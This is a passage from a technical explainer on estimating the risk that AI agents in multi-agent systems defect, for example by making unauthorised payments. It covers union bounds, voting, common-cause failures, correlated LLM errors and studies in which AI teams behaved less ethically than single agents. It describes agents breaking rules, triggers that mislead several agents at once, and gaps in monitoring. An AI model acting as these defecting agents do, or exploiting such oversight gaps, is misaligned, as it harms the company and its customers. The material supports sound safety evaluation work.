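With a defection probability of 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million for each payment. Over 10,000 payments the risk is 0.03%, compared with 63% when a single agent decides each one. To keep the system's risk at 1%, each agent's defection probability can now be as high as about 1 in 1,700.

Unlike the union bound, this result depends on the agents failing independently. If the three agents always defected on the same payments, the system would fail once in 10,000 payments, as often as a single agent would.

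Voting also helps only with actions that require a vote. The three agents perform 30,000 runs in total, with a 95% chance of at least one defection. If the vote blocks those defections, they do no harm and the company gets a warning. But if each agent can also email customers' bank details to an outsider without a vote, the two extra agents triple the number of runs in which a leak could happen.

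### Combining the tests of ten different agents

These calculations all treat $p$ as known, but a test gives only an upper bound on it. Suppose the company's ten agents use ten different models, and each completes 1,000 trials without a defection. The upper bound for each agent is then about 0.3%. If each agent runs once per round, adding the ten bounds suggests that up to 3% of rounds could contain a defection. For $n$ trials per agent without a defection, the sum is $30/n$.

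That sum is far too pessimistic because it uses the highest plausible rate for all ten agents at once. An agent with a rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of a clean record, so ten such agents would all have clean records with probability $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion.

It is better to ask how likely the ten clean records are together. If the tests are independent, that probability is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)^n = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)\right]^n = (1-q)^n,$$

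where $q$ is the chance that a round contains at least one defection. This is the same expression as for a single agent with $n$ clean trials, so it gives the same upper bound, $q \approx 3/n$. After 1,000 clean trials per agent, the bound for a whole round is 0.3%.

Engineers call a system that fails when any one part fails a series system. In *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov credit this result to Mirnyi and Solovyev, who published it in 1964. The book explains it without algebra by treating the tested parts as if they had been assembled into complete systems. For agents, the first trial of each makes one clean round, the second trial of each makes another, and 1,000 trials of each make 1,000 clean rounds. If one agent has only 100 trials, the company can assemble only 100 rounds, and the bound is about 3% however many trials the other nine have completed.

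The theory behind this comes from a method Robert Buehler published in 1957. Before the test, the statistician ranks every possible set of results from most to least reassuring. The upper bound is the highest system failure rate that would still give more than a 5% chance of results at least as reassuring as those observed. A clean record is the most reassuring result possible, so for a clean record the method reduces to the calculation above.

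*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example of a system with two parts, one tested six times and the other eight, without a failure. At 90% confidence, Buehler's method gives an upper bound of 31.9% on the system's failure rate. Multiplying separate limits on the two parts' reliability gives a bound of 58.3% if each limit is made stricter so that both hold together with 90% confidence. Without that adjustment the bound is 48.9%, but the two limits are guaranteed to hold together only 81% of the time. For the company's ten agents, the same adjustment would raise the sum of the separate bounds from $30/n$ to about $53/n$.

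### How much of this depends on independence

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows that bounds on series systems don't require the parts to fail independently in use. Bishop and Povyakalo developed their method for systems such as the protection software of nuclear power stations, where engineers may have to test one component at a time because the whole system isn't available. If the company tests its agents separately, the probability of ten clean records is still the product of each agent's probability of a clean record, and ten clean records limit the sum $p_1 + \dots + p_{10}$ to about $3/n$. By the union bound, the risk in a round can't exceed that sum, whether or not the agents defect together.

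The tests themselves have to be independent, which they are not if all ten agents get the same 1,000 scenarios. Suppose every agent defects on the same rare kind of invoice, which makes up 0.3% of payments. There is a 5% chance that the 1,000 scenarios include no such invoice, in which case all ten records are clean. In deployment each agent handles different payments, so about 3% of rounds would contain a defection. Each agent therefore needs its own random sample of scenarios from the company's work, or the bound goes back to $30/n$.

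For systems other than series systems, Bishop and Povyakalo list the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would make the system fail. They add up the clean trials of the components in each combination, then divide 3 by the lowest total to get the bound. In a two-of-three vote, any two agents form such a combination. If each agent has $n$ clean trials, the lowest total is $2n$ and the bound is $1.5/n$. With 1,000 trials per agent, that is 0.15% of payments.

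If the three agents do fail independently, the same record supports a much lower bound. It limits the sum of the three rates to about $3/n$, and two defections on one payment are most likely when the rates are equal, at $1/n$ each. The bound is then

$$3\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{3}{n^2},$$

or 3 in a million after 1,000 trials each. That is 500 times lower than 0.15%, and the entire difference comes from an assumption that separate tests can't check. Without it, the company would get a better bound by giving all 3,000 trials to a single agent and letting that agent decide alone, since 3,000 clean trials give 0.1%. The vote might still make the system safer, but these tests wouldn't show it.

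### Ten copies of one agent

A company is more likely to deploy ten copies of one agent than ten different agents. The copies share one unknown defection rate $p$, so the chance of a defection in a round is about $10p$. If the agent completes $M$ clean trials, the bound on $p$ is $3/M$ and the bound for a round is $30/M$. To lower the bound for a round to $3/n$, the company needs $M = 10n$ clean trials, the same total as for ten different agents with $n$ trials each. Gnedenko and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for groups of identical parts.

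Testing one copy 1,000 times gives a bound of about 3% for a round of ten runs, one by each copy; the 0.3% bound applies only to a single run. A 1% risk over the whole exposure also requires three million trials in total, whether one agent completes all of them or ten different agents complete about 300,000 each.

Splitting the trials equally is best only when the agents do equal amounts of work. Suppose one agent handles 5,500 of the 10,000 payments and the other nine handle 500 each. If every agent has 1,000 clean trials, the results are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% for the busiest agent, which would give an expected 16.5 unauthorised payments. Dividing the same 10,000 trials in proportion to the number of payments each agent handles lowers the upper bound on the expected number of unauthorised payments to 3.

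The system's structure also matters. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a system that fails if component A fails, or if B and C both fail. With 3,000 clean tests split evenly, the bound is 0.3%. Giving A 1,500 tests and B and C 750 each lowers it to 0.2%, because A has no backup. For more complicated systems, their *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best division of a fixed number of tests.

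### When some of the trials fail

Buehler's method also works when agents defect during the tests, but the bound becomes hard to compute. It is the worst system failure rate consistent with the results, so a computer has to search for the combination of rates that produces it. If the search stops too early, the reported bound is too low. In Li's example with six and eight clean tests, a search that stopped at a failure rate of 15% for each part would give a system failure rate of at most 27.8% instead of 31.9%. A rule that reported 27.8% after a clean record could have a true confidence below 89%, rather than the stated 90%. Li's software avoids this problem by ruling out whole regions of possible rates, but Li tried it only on systems with one or two parts.

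For ten agents, the older Lindstrom-Madden method is easier. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, describe how it turns the separate records into a single imaginary test of the system. The number of trials in that test is the smallest number that any part completed, $n_{\min}$. If part $i$ failed $y_i$ times in $n_i$ trials, the number of failures is

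$$y = n_{\min}\left[1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{y_i}{n_i}\right)\right].$$

The tester then calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound for $y$ failures in $n_{\min}$ trials. Suppose each of the company's ten agents completes 1,000 trials and one agent defects once. The imaginary test then has one defection in 1,000 trials, and the bound for a round rises from 0.3% to 0.47%.

The number of defections in the imaginary test can be a fraction. Suppose the least-tested agent never defects in 1,000 trials, another defects five times in 10,000, and the rest never defect. The imaginary test then has half a defection in 1,000 trials, and a continuous version of the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a bound of about 0.39%.

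Harris and Soms argued that the method never gives too low a bound under fairly general conditions, and that it is exact when $y$ is a whole number. *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability* (Harris and Soms, 1991) later gave counterexamples to some of these results, along with numerical examples in which the results hold at commonly used confidence levels. Those examples have only two components, so for a company with ten agents, the method is best treated as a good approximation once defections have occurred. The bound for a clean record doesn't depend on the disputed results.

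### Comparing a calculated system rate with a measured one

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares a system's measured failure rate with the rate calculated from tests of single agents. The agents read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a chemical. An answer counted as correct only if the list matched the agency's record exactly. The study measured task errors, not rule-breaking, but the arithmetic for combining agents is the same.

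Three models read the pages for nine substances ten times each. Three runs were lost to server errors, leaving 267. None of the models made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A voting step then kept each statement that a majority of the models had listed.

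If failures are independent and GPT-5-mini never fails, the vote goes wrong only when both of the other models fail. For substances with several statements, the probability of that is $0.101 \times 0.429$, or 4.3%. The researchers assumed that such substances would make up 80% of real use, which brings the overall rate to about 3.5%. Their full calculation also allowed for uncertainty about each model's rate and for a voting step that fails one time in 1,000.

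| Configuration | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from single-agent tests | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote's calculated and measured ranges overlap, but both come from the same runs, so comparing them checks the arithmetic and doesn't test a prediction on new substances. The ranges show how far the average estimate moves under different prior assumptions. They aren't 95% confidence intervals, and they leave out the uncertainty from having so few substances.

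The measured rate was lower partly because the two weaker models never failed together, although about three such runs would be expected if they failed independently. We can infer little from this about whether their failures are independent, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If each model's failing substances were chosen at random from the seven, the two models would have none in common 57% of the time. The researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of runs, the calculated range for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, which was too wide to distinguish the vote from GPT-5-mini alone.

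Voting protected the system from its weakest model's errors, but there is no clear evidence that it did better than the best model alone. Equally good agents can do much better by voting than any of them can alone, but here two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a voting system with the best single agent available, not the average one.

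They also include the possibility that the voting step itself fails. If it does so with probability $v$, and enough agents fail to lose the vote with probability $\Phi$, the system's failure rate is

$$v + (1-v)\,\Phi.$$

The combined failure rate can't be lower than the voting step's own failure rate, $v$, however good the agents are. In the study, a voting step that failed 5% of the time would have raised the calculated range to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which would have removed almost all of the advantage over using Gemini alone.

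When agents rarely defect, a much smaller fault in the software that counts their votes would matter. If each of the payment company's three agents defected independently once in 10,000 runs, a majority would defect on only 3 in 100 million payments. But if the software wrongly released one unapproved payment in 100,000, the risk of at least one failure over 10,000 payments would be 9.5% instead of 0.03%. The company should test the software as carefully as the agents, including what it does when an agent is unavailable.

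The vote's only wrong result in the study arose in that way. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree on every statement, and one of them left a statement out. For payments, requiring both remaining agents to agree would be a safe fallback, because an unapproved payment would still require both to defect. Letting one agent decide would not be safe, because if that happened for 1% of the 10,000 payments, those 100 payments would together carry a risk of about 1%, more than 30 times the risk from all the others.

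## What changes when agents share a model, a prompt or an input?

If the payment company runs ten copies of one model with one prompt, their defections can be correlated in two ways. A shared trigger, such as a misleading invoice, can make several agents defect together. The copies also have the same unknown defection rate, so an estimate that is too low for one agent is too low for all ten. Either kind of correlation can lower the chance that at least one agent defects while raising the chance that many do. Both also make a vote among the agents less safe than if they defected independently.

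### One trigger for several agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a hypothetical example of a shared trigger. Five agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, look for financial fraud. Fraudsters find a wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system then reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate, because every agent agrees.

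Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to the same root cause. For the payment company, the root cause might be an ambiguous sentence in the approval policy, and the coupling factor would be that all ten agents read it with the same model. Rewriting the sentence would make each agent less likely to fail, while removing the coupling factor would only stop the agents from failing together.

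Suppose each of the ten agents handles one payment per round for 1,000 rounds, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting on each payment. If they defect independently, the any-defection risk is 63%. Now suppose that all ten defect whenever a misleading notice reaches them, which happens in one round in 10,000, and that they never defect otherwise. Each agent's chance of defecting is unchanged, but the any-defection risk falls to 9.5%. If the agents do defect, the company makes ten unauthorised payments at once.

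A trigger doesn't have to work every time. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a copy defects on input $x$, and suppose the copies act independently once they have the input. The chance that two given copies both defect is then

$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average of $\theta$ over all inputs. The more the inputs differ in how tempting or confusing they are, the more often the copies fail together.

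For example, suppose 1% of invoices are ambiguous, and each copy defects on its own random half of those and on no others. Each copy's defection probability is then 0.5%. Two copies both defect on 0.25% of invoices, 100 times as often as they would if their defections were independent across all invoices. A two-of-three vote among copies fails on half of the ambiguous invoices, as often as a single copy does. If each copy defected on 60% of the ambiguous invoices, the vote would fail on 65% of them, more often than a single copy.

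*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same correction to voters that testers apply to repeated trials of one scenario, with $\rho$ now the correlation between two votes. In the invoice example, $\rho$ is about 0.5, so ten copies count as fewer than two independent voters.

### One unknown rate for every copy

The second kind of dependence arises without a trigger, because every run uses the same model. Suppose the company's model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it defect in 1 run in 100, and otherwise it never defects. The average defection probability is again 1 in 10,000. But over 10,000 runs, the any-defection risk is only about 1%, because the model has a 99% chance of not having the flaw. If it does have the flaw, the company should expect about 100 unauthorised payments.

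The expected number of defections is one in all three cases:

| How defections arise | Any-defection risk | Average number if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a known rate | 63% | 1.6 |
| From a trigger that affects all ten agents | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| From a possible flaw in the shared model | 1% | 100 |

For shared uncertainty in general, the any-defection risk is

$$R = 1 - E\left[(1-p)^{NT}\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^{NT},$$

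where the average is over the rates that the company considers possible and $\bar p$ is their mean. Putting the mean rate into the independent formula therefore never gives too low a risk of at least one defection. It can badly understate the chance of a large loss, though. If a single leaked file does all the harm, the company should prefer the 1% risk. If it could survive one unauthorised payment but not 100, it might prefer the 63%.

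Shared uncertainty is also easier to reduce by testing. A model with the flaw has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a defection, so if the company's model does so, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the risk of any defection falls with it. If the company already knew that its model defects once in 10,000 runs, it would learn nothing new from the same 299 trials, and the risk would stay at 63%.

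A shared prompt creates the same kind of uncertainty. In the purchasing test by Okamoto and colleagues, mentioning a small fine made most models less compliant. A company that added a mention of a small fine to a prompt used by ten agents could therefore raise the defection rate of all ten with one edit.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers can include common causes in a calculation with the simple beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, a fraction $\beta$ of each part's failures come from a cause that makes all the parts fail together, and the rest are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

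For a two-of-three vote in which each agent defects with probability $p$, the system's failure probability is approximately

$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2.$$

The first term is the chance of a common cause, and the second is the chance that two agents defect separately. With $p = 0.01$ and no common cause, the vote fails with probability 0.0003. If 10% of defections have a common cause, that probability rises to $0.001 + 0.00024$, or about 0.0012, which is about four times as high.

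The effect is much larger for agents that rarely defect, because as $p$ falls, the independent term shrinks with the square of $p$ while the common term shrinks only in proportion to $p$.

| Shared fraction | Vote fails, $p$ = 1 in 100 | Vote fails, $p$ = 1 in 10,000 | Risk over 10,000 payments, $p$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 3 in 100 million | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 1 in a million | 1.0% |
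| 10% | 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

So if the company's agents defect once in 10,000 runs, a shared fraction of 1% raises the risk over the whole exposure more than thirtyfold. Making the agents better doesn't remove the problem, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

$\beta$ is hard to choose. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 estimates it with a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training, which gives values from 0.5% to 10% depending on the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary. The checklist was also designed for physical safety equipment, so it is little help in choosing $\beta$ for copies of a language model.

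The model can also underestimate how often a two-of-three vote fails, because it assumes that a common cause affects all three agents or none. Suppose that when one agent defects, a given second agent also defects 10% of the time, and when both defect, the third does too half the time. Any of the three pairs can then defeat the vote, and with $p = 0.01$ the shared part of the failure rate is 0.2%, not the 0.1% the model gives.

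Tunctürk and colleagues used a similar split for their three voting models, but based the shared part on the best model's failure rate. Even when they assumed that all of that model's failures were shared, the upper end of the calculated range rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because the best model rarely failed. The choice of $\beta$ matters more when the agents are about equally good.

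### The widest possible bounds

A company that knows nothing about the dependence can still calculate how bad it could be. If each of three agents defects with probability 0.01, the three probabilities add up to 0.03. Each failure of a two-of-three vote takes at least two defections, so the vote can't fail with probability above

$$\frac{3 \times 0.01}{2} = 0.015.$$

The vote's failure rate can range from 0%, if no two agents ever defect on the same payment, to 1.5%, if defections always come in pairs. If the agents defect independently, the rate is 0.03%, near the bottom of this range. At the top, the vote fails more often than a single agent would.

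These limits are an example of the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that these bounds are often useless for a chain of agents in which every step must succeed. With four agents, the guaranteed success rate is zero whenever the agents' average reliability is below 75%. The bounds, which include the union bound on the any-defection risk, are much more useful when defections are rare.

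### Programs that failed together

Software engineers studied a similar question decades before language models. Some safety systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, on the assumption that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

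In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The shared faults occurred at more than one university. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. About half of all the faults involved more than one program.

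Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and they caution that their result comes from a single application. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later used a formal model of these failures and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared faults.

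### How often language models fail together

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Even after allowing for those similarities, it was higher between more accurate models, so more accurate models may not make more independent errors.

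Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong. A decision to pay or not has only one wrong answer, so the company needs to know how often two agents are wrong on the same payment. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a closer measure, correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote was right less often than the 91% expected if their errors were independent.

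All these results are about wrong answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues came closer to measuring defection by scoring each agent on whether it violated the fixed rules of its task. In 18,000 two-agent missions, one agent handed its work to another, and code checked the result. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did.

That figure is far above the 10% at the top of the IEC range, but it doesn't give a value of $\beta$ for rare defections. If the two agents failed about equally often, the reported correlations imply that each failed on roughly a third of missions. The second agent also received the first one's work, so some joint failures may come from the first agent influencing the second.

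Evidence on safety failures is more limited and more mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that most models tend to be weak against the same categories of harmful request, but it compared only five categories. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that small models trained in the same way can still fail on different prompts. Separately trained models may therefore not all fail together, but this finding gives no reason to expect the same of ten copies of one model.

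### Does mixing models help?

In the handoff experiment, using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, likewise found only a small benefit from using models from different vendors. On a mix of benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

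A company could choose its models by how differently they behave instead of by vendor. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models with a file compressor. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. The researchers adjusted the comparison for the mix of characters in each answer, then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where zero is chance, this agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above chance.

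Mixing models can also bring in worse agents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

When one defection is enough to cause harm, mixing models can raise the risk even if all of them are equally good. Suppose the company uses ten different models, and each has an independent 1% chance of having the flaw that causes defection in 1 run in 100. The chance that at least one model has the flaw is 9.6%, compared with 1% for ten copies of one model. One flawed agent would make about ten unauthorised payments in its 1,000 runs, while ten flawed copies would make about 100. Mixing therefore makes a small loss more likely and a very large one less likely. It reduces the risk of any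 harm only when several agents have to defect for an unauthorised payment to go through.

Agents that run different models can still share an input. If all three voters read the same forged approval, they may all accept it, even if one runs a different model. Having one agent check the supplier's email while ordinary code checks the approval record would probably help more than adding a second model.

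A judge model that scores an agent's test runs may make the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. A company that uses one model as both agent and judge could therefore miss violations that the model doesn't recognise.

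### Giving all agents the same test inputs

To measure joint failures, the company has to give every agent the same scenarios and record which agents defect on each one. When testing agents one by one, however, it should give each agent its own sample.

Suppose three agents each complete the same 1,000 independent scenarios, and each defects ten times, but no two defect on the same scenario. A majority vote would then never fail in the test, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, without any assumption about how the agents' defections are related. If each agent were instead tested on its own 1,000 scenarios, the vote's failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, even if each agent's defection rate were known to be exactly 1%. But if no agent defected at all, separate scenarios would give the better bound, 0.15%, because they would cover three times as many situations.

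Measuring agents in pairs doesn't show how often all of them will fail together. Suppose each of three agents defects on 10% of scenarios and each pair defects together on 1%, exactly as expected if the agents were independent. All three could still defect together on anything from 0% to 1% of scenarios, whereas full independence would give 0.1%. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%.

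Fitted models of this type can still be useful for more common failures. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used 174,384 votes by 28 AI models. They estimated the dependence between the models' errors from half of the test items and predicted how serious the committees' errors would be on the other half. Including dependence raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 84.0% to 96.7%. But Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against relying on a fitted model for a safety limit. If the model has the wrong form, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

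One method calculates the lowest success rate consistent with the measured joint failures. In a test of four agents working in sequence, this guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding four more measurements of how the agents behaved together raised the guarantee to 41.2%, without assuming anything about how the agents' failures depend on each other.

Even shared tests can't confirm failure rates as low as independence would imply. To show that a vote fails on no more than 3 in 100 million payments, the company would need about 100 million shared scenarios without a joint defection. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the same objection to voting among separately written programs. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

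Honeypots can produce enough defections to give a rough estimate of how much the agents' defections depend on each other. Suppose each agent defects in 100 of 1,000 shared honeypots, and each pair defects together in 40, when we would expect 10 if they defected independently. When one agent defects, a given second agent also defects 40% of the time. If the same were true in ordinary work, and each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting on a payment, a single agent would fail on average once in 10,000 payments. The vote would fail between 0.4 and 1.2 times, depending on how often all three agents defect together.

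A honeypot gives every agent the same temptation, but some defections in ordinary work are random slips, so the 40% might not apply there. It could also be too high if the scoring code wrongly marks some scenarios as violations for every agent. The company should have people review each joint defection before using the figure.

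## Does an agent tested alone behave the same way in a team?

An agent tested alone often behaves differently in a team. In some experiments, a team of agents built a far less safe product than a single agent running the same model, while in others the team did about as well or better. Every method of combining single-agent figures starts from each agent's own rate of rule-breaking, and even the union bound needs the rate each agent has while working with the others. If joining a team raises that rate, more solo testing won't reveal the increase.

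### A rate that depends on the other agents

An agent's defection probability can depend on its role, on the messages it receives and on what the other agents have already done. Its rate in the team is an average over the situations that arise there:

$$p_i = \sum_{m,h} P(m,h)\,P(\text{agent } i \text{ defects} \mid \text{role}, m, h),$$

where $m$ stands for the messages the agent has received, $h$ for what the others have done so far, and $P(m,h)$ for how often that combination occurs. A solo test covers only the case with no messages and no actions by others.

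Suppose one of the payment company's agents defects once in 10,000 runs when it works alone. In the team, 1% of its runs include a message from another agent that the approval is "taken care of", and in 5% of those runs it pays without checking. Its rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0006,$$

which is six times the tested rate. If the same happened to all ten agents, the company should expect six unauthorised payments over its 10,000 runs instead of one. A million solo trials would still put the rate at 1 in 10,000.

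One agent's effect on another disappears as soon as testers separate them. A shared input or flaw, by contrast, can make agents fail together even if they don't communicate.

The any-defection risk depends only on how the agents behave before any of them has defected. If an agent becomes more likely to defect after another agent has, the company will make more unauthorised payments, but the chance of at least one stays the same. Roles and ordinary messages, however, can raise that chance because they affect agents from the first run.

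### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe as a pair. In its example, a sender sends a fixed number to the other agent and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a number. When they are paired and their numbers match, the receiver runs the dangerous program.

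A list of approved agents can't always allow every safe pair while excluding the unsafe ones. If sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, the list must include all four agents to allow both pairs. It then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, even if that pair is unsafe.

Something similar could happen at the payment company without any dangerous program. An intake agent marks an invoice "approved" once it matches a purchase order. A payment agent then pays any invoice that another agent has marked "approved", treating the mark as a manager's signature. Both agents would pass a solo test, because the intake agent never pays anything and the payment agent pays only approved invoices when it works alone.

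The proof only rules out a list that accepts all safe pairs and no unsafe ones. A company could use a stricter list, with only the agents that stay safe whatever message they receive. That list would exclude both receivers, although each is harmless with the right sender. Nobody can test a language model on every possible message, but testing on many would at least find the payment agent's misreading of "approved".

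Even the strict list would miss some harm. Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can carry out a dangerous computation in pieces, although neither requests a dangerous program. For example, if the company forbids paying any supplier more than \$10,000 a day without a director's approval, two agents could break the rule together by each paying the same supplier \$6,000 on the same day. Counting each agent's defections separately would find none.

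### Consultancies and software teams

These constructions show that a team can be less safe than its members, but not how often this happens with real models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies acted against companies. In the other two, a software team built a program that had to balance a business goal against an ethical one.

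With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A judge model scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also rated single agents higher on ethics.

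Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and give two explanations. A manager agent split the task, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. The structure of the organisation mattered little across 90 randomly generated consultancies.

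The ethics gap was much smaller with a newer model, but not on every task. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 reduced the gap from 0.483 to 0.045 for the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 for a medical program, while the gap for a news recommender stayed at 0.142. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. This is weak evidence that GPT teams are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the required format.

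### One manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models to find out what causes the gap. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders couldn't message one another. For comparison, a single coder received the whole task. The researchers ran each model about 30 times in each condition.

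In the sepsis task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost \$4,000, discharging one cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

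In the news task, the agents built a program that picks 50 articles to recommend. Misinformation drew the most views, so they had to trade popularity against accuracy. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the team's average score was than the single agent's:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
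|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

With about 30 runs per condition, differences on the sepsis task have a margin of error of very roughly 14 points, so the two smallest could easily be chance, but the largest can't be. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between working alone and in a team on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company can't measure a model's gap on one task and assume it applies to others. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, Opus 4.7 had some gap and the other models had less.

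### When no agent checks the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Each coder kept to its own part, and often no agent checked whether the finished program was safe.

A judge model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18.4 points when comparing runs with the same record on testing, and to 3.9 points when comparing runs with the same record on all three behaviours, which together account for 84% of the gap.

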